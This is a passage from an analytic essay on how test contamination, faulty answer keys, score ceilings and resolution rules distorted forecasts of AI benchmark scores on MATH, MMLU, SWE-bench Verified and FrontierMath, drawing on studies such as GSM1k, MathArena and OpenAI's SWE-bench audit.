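Minerva is unusual because its developers published checks on MATH itself. For many other models, the best evidence comes from new tests. *A Careful Examination of Large Language Model Performance on Grade School Arithmetic* (Zhang, Da and colleagues, 2024) describes GSM1k, a new test modeled on GSM8K, the set of school word problems. Scale AI, the team's employer, paid people to write problems without help from language models. Each writer saw three GSM8K problems and had to write one that took a given number of steps. Other people then solved the new problems without seeing the answers, and the team discarded any problem on which the answers disagreed. This check and later ones reduced the set from 2,108 problems to 1,205.

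GSM1k and GSM8K appear to be about equally hard. When people tried to pick the one GSM1k problem out of five, they succeeded 21.8% of the time, against 20% for guessing. In 15 minutes, people solved an average of 4.36 problems from GSM1k and 4.07 from GSM8K. Two older models trained on data from before GSM8K did about equally well on both tests.

Some smaller models did clearly worse on the new problems. In the current version of the study, the largest drop is 8 points, for Yi-6B-Chat. The leading models of the time did about equally well on both sets. GPT-4o, for example, scored 93.1% on the old problems and 92.9% on the new ones.

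Zhang and colleagues reported drops of up to 13 points in the first version of their paper, a figure that is still often quoted. That version used 1,250 problems and a default setting that stopped the models after 256 tokens. The team noticed that some models could not finish their solutions, so they raised the limit to 1,000 tokens for the revision. The estimated drop for one Phi-3 model was almost 10 points in the first version, but no Phi-3 model drops by more than 4.4 points in the revision.

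A poor prompt can also hide a leak, because a model that does badly for unrelated reasons has little chance to benefit from memorised answers. With the standard prompt, DeepSeek-Math-7B-RL scored 18.7% on GSM8K and 21.7% on the new problems in GSM1k, which suggests no leak. A different prompt raised the scores to 76.0% and 69.6%, which put GSM1k 6.4 points behind.

Zhang and colleagues suggest two explanations for the leading models' good results. Their developers may have filtered the training data more carefully, or the models may have become able to solve the problems whether or not they had seen them. The researchers lean towards the second explanation because Mistral Large was the only Mistral model without signs of a leak, and it would be odd for the company to have cleaned the data for only one of its models.

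If greater ability is the reason, GSM1k is weak evidence that leaks didn't raise scores on harder tests. A model with a true accuracy of 93% can gain at most 7 percentage points from a leak, but GPT-4's MATH record in June 2023 was only 69.6%, which left much more room for memorised answers to help.

### Altered MATH problems

Huang and colleagues tested this on MATH. They had 12 doctoral students write two altered versions of 279 of the hardest problems, 115 of which came from the test set. The simple version changed the answer but not the method, and the hard version made the original method fail. The table shows results for the simple versions of the 115 test-set problems next to results from GSM1k.

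| Model | Test | Original questions | New or altered questions | Change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | GSM8K / GSM1k | 91.1% | 92.3% | +1.2 |
| GPT-4o | GSM8K / GSM1k | 93.1% | 92.9% | −0.2 |
| Claude 3 Opus | GSM8K / GSM1k | 80.2% | 82.4% | +2.2 |
| Llama 3 8B | GSM8K / GSM1k | 50.2% | 44.8% | −5.4 |
| Yi-6B-Chat | GSM8K / GSM1k | 43.7% | 35.7% | −8.0 |
| o1-mini | MATH, simple alteration | 94.8% | 97.4% | +2.6 |
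| GPT-4o | MATH, simple alteration | 64.3% | 63.5% | −0.9 |
| GPT-4 Turbo | MATH, simple alteration | 59.1% | 53.0% | −6.1 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | MATH, simple alteration | 67.0% | 60.0% | −7.0 |

The nine proprietary models, all from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic, dropped an average of 1.4 points on the altered MATH problems, though three of them improved. With only 115 problems, each is worth 0.9 points, so a change of several points in either direction may be chance. The drops for GPT-4 Turbo and Claude 3.5 Sonnet could still reflect leaks, but even these are small compared with the big forecast misses.

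Huang and colleagues report that an earlier study, by Srivastava and colleagues (2024), found much larger effects. Srivastava and colleagues turned MATH problems into templates with changeable numbers, and scores fell by 58% to 80% of their original value. The best model in that study was GPT-4. On the simple alterations, GPT-4 Turbo's score fell by 10% on the same measure. Huang and colleagues think newer models cope better with altered problems, but the difference in results may also come from the different ways of altering them. Until someone explains the disagreement, GPT-4's 2023 MATH score is less reliable than Minerva's 2022 score.

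The evidence is stronger for the later MATH scores that count for the XPT. The tournament's AI experts expected 80% for 2024, and the best score by January 2025 was 94.8%. A leak alone could explain this gap only if a model had memorised 74% of the test perfectly. That share is larger than in 2022, even though the miss is much smaller, because a leak doesn't raise the score on problems the model already solves. A model that relied this heavily on memory would do far worse on altered problems, but o1-mini, a strong model from late 2024, did slightly better on them than on the originals.

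Scores fell much further on the hard alterations. Across all 279 problems, o1-mini scored 78.5% on the hard alterations and 95.0% on the simple ones, partly because the hard versions are more difficult. In one original problem, three of ten people at a round table are chosen at random, and the solver must find the probability that they are sitting next to each other. In the altered version, the three give presentations in order, and each presenter must sit next to the following one. Claude 3.5 Sonnet sometimes ignored the order and gave the original answer, 1/12, instead of the correct 1/36.

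Huang and colleagues examined 20 errors by hand and attributed about 40% of o1-mini's, and 25% of Claude's, to this kind of memorization, in which the model applies a method it has learned where it doesn't fit. This is a weakness in the model's ability, so a MATH score can overstate how well a model handles unfamiliar problems even when no test question has leaked.

### Models that recite the test

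Some smaller models have clearly trained on test questions. Wu and colleagues gave several of them the first 60% of each question in MATH-500, a sample of 500 MATH problems. Alibaba's open model Qwen2.5-Math-7B completed 54.6% of the questions word for word, compared with 3.8% for Llama 3.1 8B. Given only "For how many positive integers n > 1 is", Qwen2.5-7B, a general model from the same family as Qwen2.5-Math-7B, supplied the rest of the question, which asks when 2²⁴ is a perfect nth power, and solved it correctly.

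Qwen2.5-Math-7B also gave the right answer to 53.6% of the questions after seeing only the first 60% of the text. On LiveMathBench, a set of newer problems, it completed none of the questions and answered 2% correctly. Skill at guessing how mathematics problems end therefore can't alone explain its results on the older questions.

But a model that can recite a question doesn't necessarily gain a point from it. When Huang and colleagues tested Qwen2.5-Math-7B-Instruct, a version trained further to follow instructions, its score on the hardest test problems fell only from 58.3% to 53.9% after the simple alteration. If the leaked share c is 54.6% and the true accuracy a is 53.9%, the formula gives about 62% for m, the accuracy on leaked questions. This estimate is rough because it combines two versions of the model and two sets of problems, and because a memorised method still helps on the altered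 problems. Even so, memorised text seems to have improved the model's accuracy on the leaked questions by less than 10 points. With m at 62% instead of 100%, a leak would have to cover 76% of MATH to explain the 2022 miss.

Leaks can also distort research on how to improve models, because gains from contamination can look like gains from better training or elicitation. In reinforcement learning, developers reward a model for correct answers so that it produces more of them. Several teams had found that Qwen models improved on MATH-500 even when the rewards were random, which should teach them nothing. Wu and colleagues repeated the experiment with newly generated arithmetic problems, and only correct rewards led to steady improvement. They conclude that the random rewards had helped the model retrieve answers it had already memorised.

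These findings are weak evidence about the forecasts, because Qwen2.5-Math-7B never came close to the best score on MATH. But they show that a developer can release a model with a large part of a well-known test in its training data, which is a reason to check record-setting models for the same problem.

### MMLU

The 2022 forecast for MMLU was closer to the result than the one for MATH, so a smaller leak could explain the miss. The forecast was 57.1% and the result was 67.5%, so perfect memorization of 24% of the test would be enough. *LLM Benchmark Datasets Should Be Contamination-Resistant* cites Meta's researchers, who found significant contamination in more than 16% of MMLU for Llama 2, their 2023 model. If the 2022 record holder had memorized 16% of the test perfectly, this would have added 6.9 points to a true accuracy of 57.1%, about two-thirds of the miss.

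That is an extreme assumption. The 16% comes from a later model, and a test question can overlap with the training data without its answer appearing there. MMLU questions come from exams and textbooks, so some of their wording will appear on ordinary web pages. Leaks could still have caused a noticeable part of the 2022 miss on MMLU, but not of the miss on MATH.

Leaks are a much weaker explanation for the June 2023 miss. Hypermind's forecasters expected 72.5%, and GPT-4 scored 86.4%. For leaks to explain that gap, GPT-4 would have had to memorize 51% of the test perfectly and score 72.5% on the rest. Hypermind's rule against models specifically trained on MMLU data could not exclude accidental leaks.

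### Older and newer contests

New contests let outsiders test even models whose training data is secret. *MathArena* (Balunovic, Dekoninck and colleagues, 2025) tests models on mathematics contests within hours or days of the event. A model released before the contest can't have trained on its problems. The paper also compares scores on the 2024 and 2025 editions of two American contests, AIME and HMMT. If a model does much better on the older edition, its training data may have included that edition's problems.

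One year's problems may be easier than another's, so the researchers used human results to correct for this. If contestants at a given rank solved 65% of the problems in 2024 and 60% in 2025, a model that scores 60% on the 2025 problems should score about 65% on the 2024 problems. A higher score on the 2024 problems is a sign of contamination.

On AIME, many models scored 10% to 20% higher on the 2024 problems than expected from this comparison, and QwQ-Preview-32B scored about 40% higher. These differences are some of the largest effects in any of the studies, and most leading models show signs of them. The differences were much smaller on HMMT, probably because it is less well known and fewer of its problems end up in training data.

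The estimates are uncertain because each edition of AIME has only 30 problems, and difficulty for people may not match difficulty for models. New contests can also contain problems that aren't entirely new. Balunovic and colleagues found similar versions of eight AIME 2025 problems and one HMMT 2025 problem online. Most of these problems were easy, and the researchers don't think they changed the overall results. If the online versions did raise scores on the newer edition, the comparison understates the effect of the leak.

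A 15-point effect would be as large as the AI experts' miss on MATH for 2024. But contamination on AIME 2024 does not imply similar contamination on MATH, where o1-mini did well on altered problems. The AIME result is more relevant to forecasts about AIME, or about other small, famous tests that developers use to compare their models.

The new contests also show large improvements that leaks can't explain. Models released before September 2024, such as GPT-4o, solved less than 10% of HMMT 2025. OpenAI's o1, which was trained to reason at length, scored much higher, and it was also released before the contest. By late 2025, GPT-5 averaged 91.3% across four contests from that year. GPT-5 came out after those contests, so its training data could have contained some of the problems, but it did nearly as well on the less famous contests as on AIME.

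### Practising for the test

Leaks don't explain every drop on new questions. Zhang and colleagues measured each model's likelihood of generating the text of GSM8K, which should be higher if the model has seen that text. Models with higher likelihoods tended to have larger drops on GSM1k, but the rank correlation was only 0.36. The Llemma models had high likelihoods and almost no drop. Their training data is public and contains a few GSM8K problems, so a small leak doesn't necessarily inflate a model's score.

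Math-Shepherd, a model based on Mistral, scored 7.2 points lower on the new problems than on GSM8K, although it was fairly unlikely to reproduce the GSM8K text. Its developers had used a second model to reward good solution steps. Zhang and colleagues suspect that these rewards passed on the correct reasoning for GSM8K problems, even if the problems never appeared in the training data.

Practice on the kind of task a test contains falls between leaks and general learning. Dominguez-Olmedo, Dorner and Hardt (2024) call this training on the test task, and argue that it confounds comparisons between models. For example, a developer can train a model on thousands of multiple-choice questions in the style of MMLU, none of them from the test. The model's score will rise because it gets used to the format and to common types of question. Another model with the same knowledge but no such practice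 will look weaker than it is.

Minerva may have benefited from training on problems similar to those in the MATH benchmark. Lewkowycz and colleagues trained it further on the official MATH training problems, and its score didn't improve, although the same training helped PaLM considerably. A likely reason is that the web pages in Minerva's training data already contained many similar problems, including those on homework-help sites.

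GSM1k and MathArena can't measure the effect of training on similar questions, because that training helps just as much on new questions of the same type. The gain from it counts as capability if the forecast was about contest problems, but part of the gain is an artifact if people read the forecast as one about mathematical ability in general. Measuring that part would take a different kind of test.

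### Secret training data and newer leaks

Most of these studies examined models from 2025 or earlier, and the problem may be getting worse. *Benchleaking Is Accelerating* (2026) looked at 20 benchmarks and found that some base models, which are not yet trained to follow instructions, could reproduce whole test questions and their reference answers. When the researchers gave no credit for leaked questions, some scores fell substantially and the models' ranking changed.

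Giving no credit for leaked questions overcorrects, because the model might have solved many of them anyway. If a fifth of a test has leaked and a model's true accuracy is 80%, memorizing all the leaked answers raises its score to 84%. Counting the leaked questions as wrong lowers it to 64%. Excluding them gives the correct 80%, if they are as hard as the rest. The lower scores from a study that gives no credit for leaked questions therefore shouldn't replace the published ones when judging forecasters.

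Companies rarely publish what their leading models trained on, so outsiders can't count how many test questions leaked. They can only estimate how much higher a model scores on old questions than on new ones. This estimate is more useful than a count for judging forecasts, because a leaked question doesn't distort the score if the model could have solved it anyway. But each estimate applies to only one test and one version of a model. For example, GPT-4's good results on GSM1k don't rule out that MMLU questions leaked into its training data, which only OpenAI can search.

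## Score ceilings and faulty test questions

Better testing methods and leaked questions usually raise the record score, which makes forecasters look too cautious. A score ceiling can instead make a large underestimate of AI look small, because further improvement barely changes the score once the best systems are close to the maximum.

### How a ceiling limits the miss

An underestimate can't be larger than the distance between the forecast and the highest attainable score. The XPT's AI experts predicted 80% on MATH for 2024, so a perfect score would have beaten their forecast by only 20 points, and the actual score beat it by 14.8. Hypermind's forecasters had predicted 12.7% for 2022, so they could have underestimated the score by up to 87.3 points, and they underestimated it by 37.6.

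A benchmark is saturated when its top scores are so near the maximum that it no longer separates systems. Two models that score 97% and 98% on a 500-question test differ by five questions. That gap could be luck, even if one model would do far better on harder problems.

A ceiling below 100% can also make a sound judgment look like an overestimate. Suppose a forecaster correctly expects AI to master the material on a test and predicts 99%. If the answer key is wrong for 6% of the questions, a model that knows all of it scores 94%, and the forecast looks 5 points too high.

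### Steps near the ceiling

Log-odds give more weight to gains near the ceiling. If the ceiling is 100%, a rise from 50% to 60% moves the odds of a right answer from 1 to 1.5 and adds 0.41 to the log-odds. A rise from 90% to 95% moves the odds from 9 to 19 and adds 0.75, nearly twice as much. The second rise also removes a larger share of the model's errors, half rather than a fifth.

Hypermind's forecast for MATH missed by 1.94 in log-odds, and the XPT experts' forecast missed by 1.52. The experts' miss was therefore 78% as large as Hypermind's in log-odds, compared with 39% as large in percentage points.

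This scale assumes that an improvement in ability adds the same amount to the log-odds of solving every question. The log-odds of the whole-test score rise by exactly that amount only if all the questions are equally hard, and real tests mix easy and hard questions. In an invented test that is half easy and half hard, a model that solves 50% of the hard questions solves 98% of the easy ones. Going from 50% to 60% on the whole test then takes 0.88 units of ability, while going from 90% to 95% takes only 0.80. At 50%, the model already solves most of the easy questions but few of the hard ones, so it has to improve a lot to gain a few points.

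The result also depends on the highest attainable score. If that were 97% on MATH instead of 100%, the experts' miss in log-odds would grow from 1.52 to 2.21, while Hypermind's would hardly change, at 1.97, so the experts would have made the larger error. Log-odds are only useful near the top of a test if someone has checked how many of its questions can be answered correctly.

### Wrong answers in the MMLU key

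An MMLU answer counts as right only if it matches the letter in the answer key, so a model that answers correctly loses the point when the key is wrong. In *Are We Done with MMLU?*, Gema, Leang and colleagues (2024) had 14 experts check 5,700 questions, 100 from each of the 57 subjects. More than 9% were faulty. After weighting each subject by its number of questions, the team estimated that 6.49% of the whole test is faulty.

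Some questions have the wrong option marked as correct. Others have two right answers or none, or leave out necessary information. One econometrics question, for example, asks about an "equation 16" that appears nowhere. In College Chemistry, copying errors turned part of the question into option A and dropped option D. Virology was the worst subject, with faults in 57 of its 100 questions.

A model that answers every sound question correctly and never matches the key on a faulty one would score 93.5%. If it matched the key on a quarter of the faulty questions, as blind guessing would, it would score 95.1%. The real maximum may be slightly higher, because a good reader can often tell what a badly worded question means.

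Both of the MMLU results that Hypermind's forecasters missed were below this range. Assuming 25% on the faulty questions, the scores convert as follows:

| MMLU | Forecast | Result | Miss | Miss on sound questions only |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| June 2022 | 57.1% | 67.5% | 10.4 points | 11.1 points |
| June 2023 | 72.5% | 86.4% | 13.9 points | 14.9 points |

Faulty questions therefore made the underestimation look about a point smaller in each year, so they can't explain any of it. They matter more in log-odds, where lowering the ceiling from 100% to 95.1% increases the 2023 miss from 0.88 to 1.13, because GPT-4 had less room left to improve.

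By the end of 2023, Gemini Ultra's score of 90.0% was 3.5 to 5 points below the ceiling. A forecaster who then predicted 97% for a later year chose a score that a model could hardly reach without memorising wrong answers.

Gema and colleagues looked for signs that models had memorized the answer key. Models generally did worse on faulty questions than on sound ones, but in Professional Law and Formal Logic some models did about as well or better on the faulty ones. The law result is weak evidence of memorization, since many of the questions assume American law without saying so, and a model that makes the same assumption will match the key without having seen it. The Formal Logic result is more suggestive of memorization because many of the keyed answers are wrong.

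Removing the faulty questions also changed the rankings. In Virology, Meta's largest Llama 3.1 model went from 16th place to a tie for first. But the new ranking covered only ten models and 43 sound questions, and the Llama model led Claude 3.5 Sonnet by one question.

### Code tests that reject correct fixes

SWE-bench Verified consists of 500 problems from 12 open-source Python projects. The model gets a bug report or feature request, along with the code from before a human developer resolved it, and has to write a change that resolves it. A program then runs tests that failed before the human fix and should now pass, along with tests that passed before and should still pass. The model doesn't see these tests. Because they accompanied one specific fix, they sometimes require details that an equally good fix would lack.

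OpenAI had tried to remove such problems when it created the benchmark in 2024. Three experts reviewed each of 1,699 problems from an older set, and OpenAI kept 500. OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) describes a second audit, of the 138 problems that its o3 model had not solved consistently in 64 attempts. At least six engineers reviewed each problem, and another team checked every fault they reported. They found that at least 82 of the 138 problems (59.4%) were flawed, or 16.4% of the whole benchmark.

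In 49 of them, the tests were too narrow. One problem asks for a change that lets a diagram-drawing tool read Python's type hints. Its tests import a function called get_annotation, which the problem never mentions, so a correct solution that uses a different name fails. In another 26, the tests were too wide. For example, one human fix had dealt with three separate bug reports, and the tests cover all three, but the problem describes only one. The remaining seven had other faults.

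Epoch AI had estimated a much lower figure, 5% to 10%. In *What skills does SWE-bench Verified evaluate?*, Brand and Denain (2025) took the five best submissions on the public leaderboard and found 85 problems that none of them had solved. They examined 40 of these by hand, judging strictly to get an upper bound, and classed 14 as invalid. At that rate, about 30 of the 85 would be invalid, or 6% of the benchmark. Assuming the same rate among problems that only one or two of the five had solved brings the total to 10%.

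Each estimate implies a different ceiling if no model can pass a flawed problem:

| Basis | Flawed problems | Implied ceiling |
|---|---|---|
| Brand and Denain, low estimate | 5% | 95% |
| Brand and Denain, high estimate | 10% | 90% |
| OpenAI's audit | 16.4% | 83.6% |

But models do pass some flawed problems. Epoch AI found that 87% of the problems had been solved by at least one of the many models it had tested. If OpenAI's audit is right, at least 17 of those solved problems must be flawed. OpenAI describes the flawed problems as "extremely difficult or impossible", so some may be solvable, and it reports that its GPT-5.2 model solved 31 problems it had considered almost impossible. If these 31 are among the 82, excluding them leaves 51 and raises the ceiling to 89.8%, close to Brand and Denain's high estimate. The two organisations seem to disagree mainly about what counts as a flaw,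 and less about how many problems models cannot solve.

A single model's ceiling could also be below 87%, because that figure pools the successes of many models, some of which may have passed a flawed test by luck or from memory. For a model that has never seen the fixes, a ceiling in the high 80s seems most likely, though it could be a few points higher or lower.

Forecasters predicted a top score of 88% by the end of 2025, but the record was 80.9%. If the benchmark's ceiling was 83.6%, at least 4.4 of the missing 7.1 points were unattainable. If it was 90% or more, 88% was attainable and the models fell short. Epoch AI doubts that flawed problems limited scores to 80%, and suggests that the models may still have been failing some sound problems.

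Epoch AI's own tests show that a tester can easily mistake a poor setup for a score ceiling. According to its *SWE-bench Verified* page, scores improved significantly after Epoch AI upgraded its scaffold, test environments and token limits in February 2026. Epoch AI now labels the benchmark "Flawed". It also leaves out 16 problems that don't run reliably on its machines, but this has little effect, and models had already solved 11 of them in other tests.

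### Scores above the ceiling

If the 82 problems were impossible without inside knowledge, any score above 83.6% would be a sign of leakage. A model scoring 90% would have to pass at least 32 of the 82, and one scoring 95% at least 57.

OpenAI has evidence that models had such knowledge. One problem in Django, a popular web framework, has tests that require a parameter called edit_only, which the problem description doesn't specify. GPT-5.2 wrote in its reasoning that this parameter had been added around version 4.1. OpenAI also had GPT-5 question three other models about each problem for up to 15 turns. For some problems, GPT-5.2 and Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 reproduced details of the original fix, as did Google's Gemini 3 Flash when given only the problem's ID number.

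These examples show that all three models had some of the fixes in their training data, but not how many points this added to their scores. GPT-5 had the fixes and prompted the models specifically to elicit them, and a model gets no such help when it works on a bug in the benchmark. The Django example is also ambiguous, because knowledge of what changed in a new version of Django is useful in programming. It is an unfair advantage here only because the benchmark has the model work on an old version as if the new one did not exist.

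A model can also pass a narrow test without any leak. If a project names its functions consistently, a good programmer may choose the expected name. A score of 85% or 90% is therefore weak evidence of leakage by itself. A score above 95% would be stronger evidence, because even Brand and Denain's lowest estimate of the share of flawed problems puts the ceiling at 95%. Checking the model's solutions to the flawed problems would be better. If they contained arbitrary names that appear in the original fix but not in the problem or the surrounding code, that would be hard to explain unless the model had memorized the fix.

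Some tests have the opposite fault and accept bad solutions, which raises scores. Brand and Denain warn that a fix can pass every test and still introduce a new bug. METR (2026), a research organisation that measures AI capabilities, asked project maintainers whether they would accept model-written fixes for SWE-bench problems. Maintainers would have accepted only 68% of the original human fixes, so METR used 68% as the baseline for comparing the models. The score ceiling was therefore lower under human review than under the automatic tests.

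OpenAI stopped reporting SWE-bench Verified and recommended SWE-Bench Pro, which has longer and more realistic tasks. The best models' scores on its 731 public tasks rose from 23.3% to 80.3% in eight months. OpenAI has since audited SWE-Bench Pro for flaws as well.

### How common saturation is

*When AI Benchmarks Plateau* (Akhtar, Reuel and colleagues, 2026) examined 60 text-based benchmarks and found high or very high saturation in 29. It calls a benchmark saturated if the top models' scores are too close to tell apart statistically and near the highest score the benchmark seems to allow. If the scores are that close together but far from the maximum, it calls the benchmark stagnated, because better models' scores may separate again.

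Their index compares the gap between the best and fifth-best scores with the uncertainty in that gap:

S = exp(−R²), where R = (best score − fifth-best score) / standard error of the difference

S is 1 when the two scores are equal and falls towards 0 as the gap between them grows. Akhtar and colleagues count an S of 0.7 or more as high saturation.

The standard error normally depends on the number of questions, n. The researchers use the square root of n instead, so that a few enormous benchmarks don't dominate the results. This makes the scores look much less certain. Suppose the best model scores 81% on a 500-question test and the fifth-best scores 77%. With all 500 questions, S is 0.09. With the square root, the test counts as having only about 22 questions, and S rises to 0.90. When the researchers tested this choice, the order of the benchmarks stayed similar, but only 18% stayed in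 the same category. The finding that nearly half of the benchmarks are saturated therefore depends heavily on the formula.

The index also doesn't measure how close scores are to the maximum possible score. It treats the best score so far as the ceiling, so five models clustered around 30% can count as saturating a test. Saturation hides progress in the way that matters for forecasts only when scores are near the true maximum, so the 29 benchmarks probably include some where a large underestimate would still show.

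Many researchers expected private test sets, whose questions stay secret, to take longer to saturate. Akhtar and colleagues found no significant difference in saturation between private and public benchmarks and concluded that secrecy alone doesn't prevent it. But their sample contained only four private benchmarks and 56 public ones, so the study could have missed a considerable benefit. The result is also weak evidence about whether leaks inflate scores, because a private test can prevent that and still saturate as models learn to solve it.

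Older benchmarks were more often saturated (54.5% of those over five years old, compared with 42.9% of those under two), but this difference was not statistically significant either. Larger tests were less saturated, partly because of how the index is calculated. More questions reduce the standard error, which lowers S even when the scores are the same. Tests written by experts also seemed to take longer to saturate. This may matter more to forecasters, because a hard test leaves more room below the maximum score for forecast errors to show.

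### The correction of FrontierMath

Test questions written by experts can still have wrong answer keys. FrontierMath is Epoch AI's collection of original mathematics problems, many of which would take a researcher hours or days. In May 2026, *FrontierMath Tiers 1-4* carried a notice that an AI-assisted review had flagged fatal errors in about a third of the problems. *FrontierMath Tiers 1-3 (v2)* records a higher final count. On June 12, Epoch AI corrected 135 problems and removed 12, together 42% of the original 350.

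If no model could get credit for a faulty problem, the highest possible score on the old version was 58%. Epoch AI's *The Epoch Brief* (2026) reports that all scores rose on the corrected version, while the ranking of the models stayed similar. This would be expected if the faults had lowered every model's score by roughly the same proportion. Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 led at the time, with 87% on the main set and 88% on the 43 hardest problems. A model that solves 87% of sound problems could have scored as low as 50% on the old version.

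The errors may also have hidden a large miss in a forecast that looked almost perfect. In the survey that produced the 88% forecast for SWE-bench Verified, the median forecast for FrontierMath at the end of 2025 was 40%, and the result was 40.7%. That result included the faulty problems. If the best model got no credit for those, it solved about 70% of the sound ones. In that case, forecasters who thought they were predicting the share of solvable problems that AI could solve were about 30 points too low.

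Thirty points is an upper limit, because a model may have matched the old key on some of the faulty problems. The figure also doesn't apply to forecasters who simply extended the trend in published scores. The same errors had lowered those earlier scores, so these forecasters had partly allowed for the errors without knowing about them.

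## Which result counts as the record

Even a test without faulty questions can have several top scores on the same day. One developer lets its model run programs, another takes a vote over hundreds of attempts, and a better result may sit unpublished inside a company. Whoever resolves a forecasting question has to pick one of these numbers, and the choice can change how far off the forecast was, or whether it was too high or too low.

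### What the wording leaves open

Humanity's Last Exam is a benchmark of very difficult academic questions. *What will be the best AI performance on Humanity's Last Exam* is a market on Manifold, a website where people bet play money on future events. After people had already bet on the outcome, one trader asked whether models that use tools or search the web were eligible. Another thought that an AI system with any tool is still an AI system, but agreed to exclude live chat with human experts when someone asked about it.

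Hypermind's rules, which *Forecasting ML benchmarks in 2023* (Steinhardt, 2022) reproduces in full, were more careful. For MATH, a model could write out its working and train on anything except the test set. The model didn't have to be public, but its score had to appear in a paper or through a company's official channels. The rules didn't mention calculators, limit the number of attempts, or require a model to be run on the whole test. GPT-4's 69.6% came from 500 of the 5,000 test problems, which gives it a margin of error of about 4 points.

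The MMLU rules were stricter about training than the MATH rules because they banned models specifically trained on MMLU data. They also relied on a public leaderboard to settle doubtful cases, while Steinhardt decided those himself for MATH. The leaderboard listed GPT-3 at 43.9% with a few worked examples and at 53.9% after further training, which gives an idea of how much a rule about training can matter.

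Other questions count only models that the public can use. One example is Metaculus' *On January 1, 2025, which frontier AI lab will have a publicly available model* (2024), about which lab would lead on MMLU. This rule would have changed the size of the best-known miss. In June 2022, Google reported that Minerva scored 50.3% on MATH, but it had not released the model. The same paper reported 19.1% for OpenAI's davinci-002, which anyone could use. If that was the best published score for a public model, Hypermind's forecast of 12.7% would have missed by 6.4 points instead of 37.6.

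A public-only rule suits a forecast about what people will be able to do with AI on a given date, while Hypermind's rule is better for a forecast about what researchers have achieved. Minerva shows that what researchers have achieved can be far ahead of what the public can use, although part of this gap comes from a difference in testing. Minerva's score used majority voting, and nobody reported a score for davinci-002 with that method.

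### The MATH record of June 2023

Metaculus resolved its MATH question for June 30, 2023 at 69.6%. Lightman and colleagues had published that majority-voting score a month earlier, along with the 78.2% that GPT-4 reached with a judge model. Steinhardt excluded the higher score because the researchers had trained the judge on data that the rules did not allow, as he explains in *AI forecasting two years in*.

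MATH has 7,500 training problems and 5,000 test problems. Lightman and colleagues moved 4,500 of the test problems into the judge's training data and kept only the remaining 500 for the evaluation. This broke the rule against training on the test set.

The judge had not trained on the 500 problems used for the 78.2% score, and it also did well on recent exams from outside MATH, so the score was not inflated. At most, the extra practice problems gave it some advantage over systems whose developers had kept to the official training set. A judge trained only on the official problems would probably still have beaten the official record of 69.6%, so that record understated what GPT-4 could do with a good method for choosing among its solutions.

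The rule still has a practical advantage, because a resolver can easily check whether a team trained on test problems. It is much harder to check how well the team kept the other 500 separate. Allowing exceptions for careful researchers would have forced Steinhardt to judge how careful each team had been.

He also had a stake in the outcome, because he was both forecasting and resolving the question, which he called "perhaps a bit sketchy". His median forecast of 73% was 5.2 points below the judge's result and 3.4 points above the official one. Ruling for the official result therefore helped him a little, but the decision follows so directly from the wording that a neutral resolver would most likely have made it too.

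### The argument over calculators

Zhou and colleagues reported in August 2023 that GPT-4 scored 84.3% by running programs. This was too late for the June deadline, whether or not the rules allowed tools. The result still started an argument in the comments on Steinhardt's post because the question had two more dates to come.

The commenter who had helped collect the human scores for MATH based the no-calculator rule on a clarification from early 2022. But that clarification was a comment on a different Metaculus question, opened by Matthew Barnett in December 2021, about the best MATH score by 2025. Another reader objected that the text of Steinhardt's question contained no such restriction, and the commenter accepted that this might be so.

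Steinhardt seems to have assumed in 2022 that calculators were allowed. In *Forecasting ML benchmarks in 2023* he mentioned no ban and listed calculators as a way to raise the MATH record. He gave a roughly 50% chance that someone would try one within a year, provided that at least one company published a paper focused on mathematics. He also estimated that calculation errors lowered Minerva's score by about 15 points and would be fairly easy to fix.

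The argument for the ban is that MATH is supposed to measure problem-solving. The contests its problems come from don't allow calculators, and the people whose scores serve as the human comparison worked without them. In the commenter's view, brute-forcing answers with a script removes nearly all of the test's information about problem-solving. The commenter noted that some contests do allow calculators, but they offer far fewer good questions. The commenter had no objection to calculators on MMLU, because many of the exams it draws on permit them.

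One reader replied that counting results achieved with a calculator better serves the benchmark's ultimate purpose, because people cannot align AI systems (make them act as intended) by banning them from using symbolic logic. Another objection was that the calculator runs on the same hardware as the model, and that a model could in theory contain a calculator. The commenter answered that a human brain is also a computing machine, yet exams that ban calculators still allow mental arithmetic.

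The ban makes sense for comparing a model with human contestants, or with Minerva, which had no tools, but less sense for predicting how useful AI will be to someone with a mathematics problem. The claim that scripts destroy nearly all of the test's information also seems too strong, because GPT-4 still failed 15.7% of the problems even with unlimited programs, repeated checking and a vote over 16 attempts. A plain calculator is far less powerful than a program that searches for answers. Steinhardt cites a result in which a calculator raised PaLM's score on school word problems by only 4 points.

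The ban delayed high scores but did not prevent them. The question with the clarification resolved at 94.8% in January 2025, more than 10 points above the disputed result.

The ruling on training data and the late arrival of the code result both made the official miss smaller for forecasters who had been too low. In July 2022, Hypermind's median forecast for June 2023 was 64.1%, which was 5.5 points below the official result. The miss would have been 14.1 points if the judge's result had counted, and 20.2 if the code result had arrived in time. The Metaculus crowd's median was 76.3%, so excluding the judge's result turned a 1.9-point underestimate into a 6.7-point overestimate.

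### Results that nobody reports

A rule can only choose among published scores, and sometimes nobody has published the best one. In July 2022, the MMLU record was 67.5%, from Chinchilla, a model made by DeepMind. Minerva was much better on the science and mathematics subjects, with 75.0% against Chinchilla's 54.9%. These make up 19 of the 57 subjects, so using Minerva for them and Chinchilla for the rest would add:

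(75.0 − 54.9) × 19/57 = 6.7 points

That calculation gives 74.2%, and Steinhardt wrote that MMLU performance was in some sense already there. Nobody had run the two models in combination, partly because they belonged to different organisations, DeepMind and Google. A reader of *Forecasting ML benchmarks in 2023* later pointed out that Google's Flan-PaLM had reached 75.2%. Flan-PaLM used another method, so its result doesn't confirm the calculation, but it suggests that 67.5% was out of date.

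An even better result already existed. A participant in both Hypermind's contest and the XPT commented on Steinhardt's later post that they had skipped the MMLU question because they knew GPT-4's result many months before the public did. The other forecasters were partly predicting when OpenAI would publish it.

Whether such a lag makes the miss larger or smaller depends on when it occurs. Let the gap be the distance between the published record and the best score that existing models could reach. For a forecaster who correctly predicts the improvement in ability, but adds it to the published record:

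miss = gap at the time of the forecast − gap at resolution

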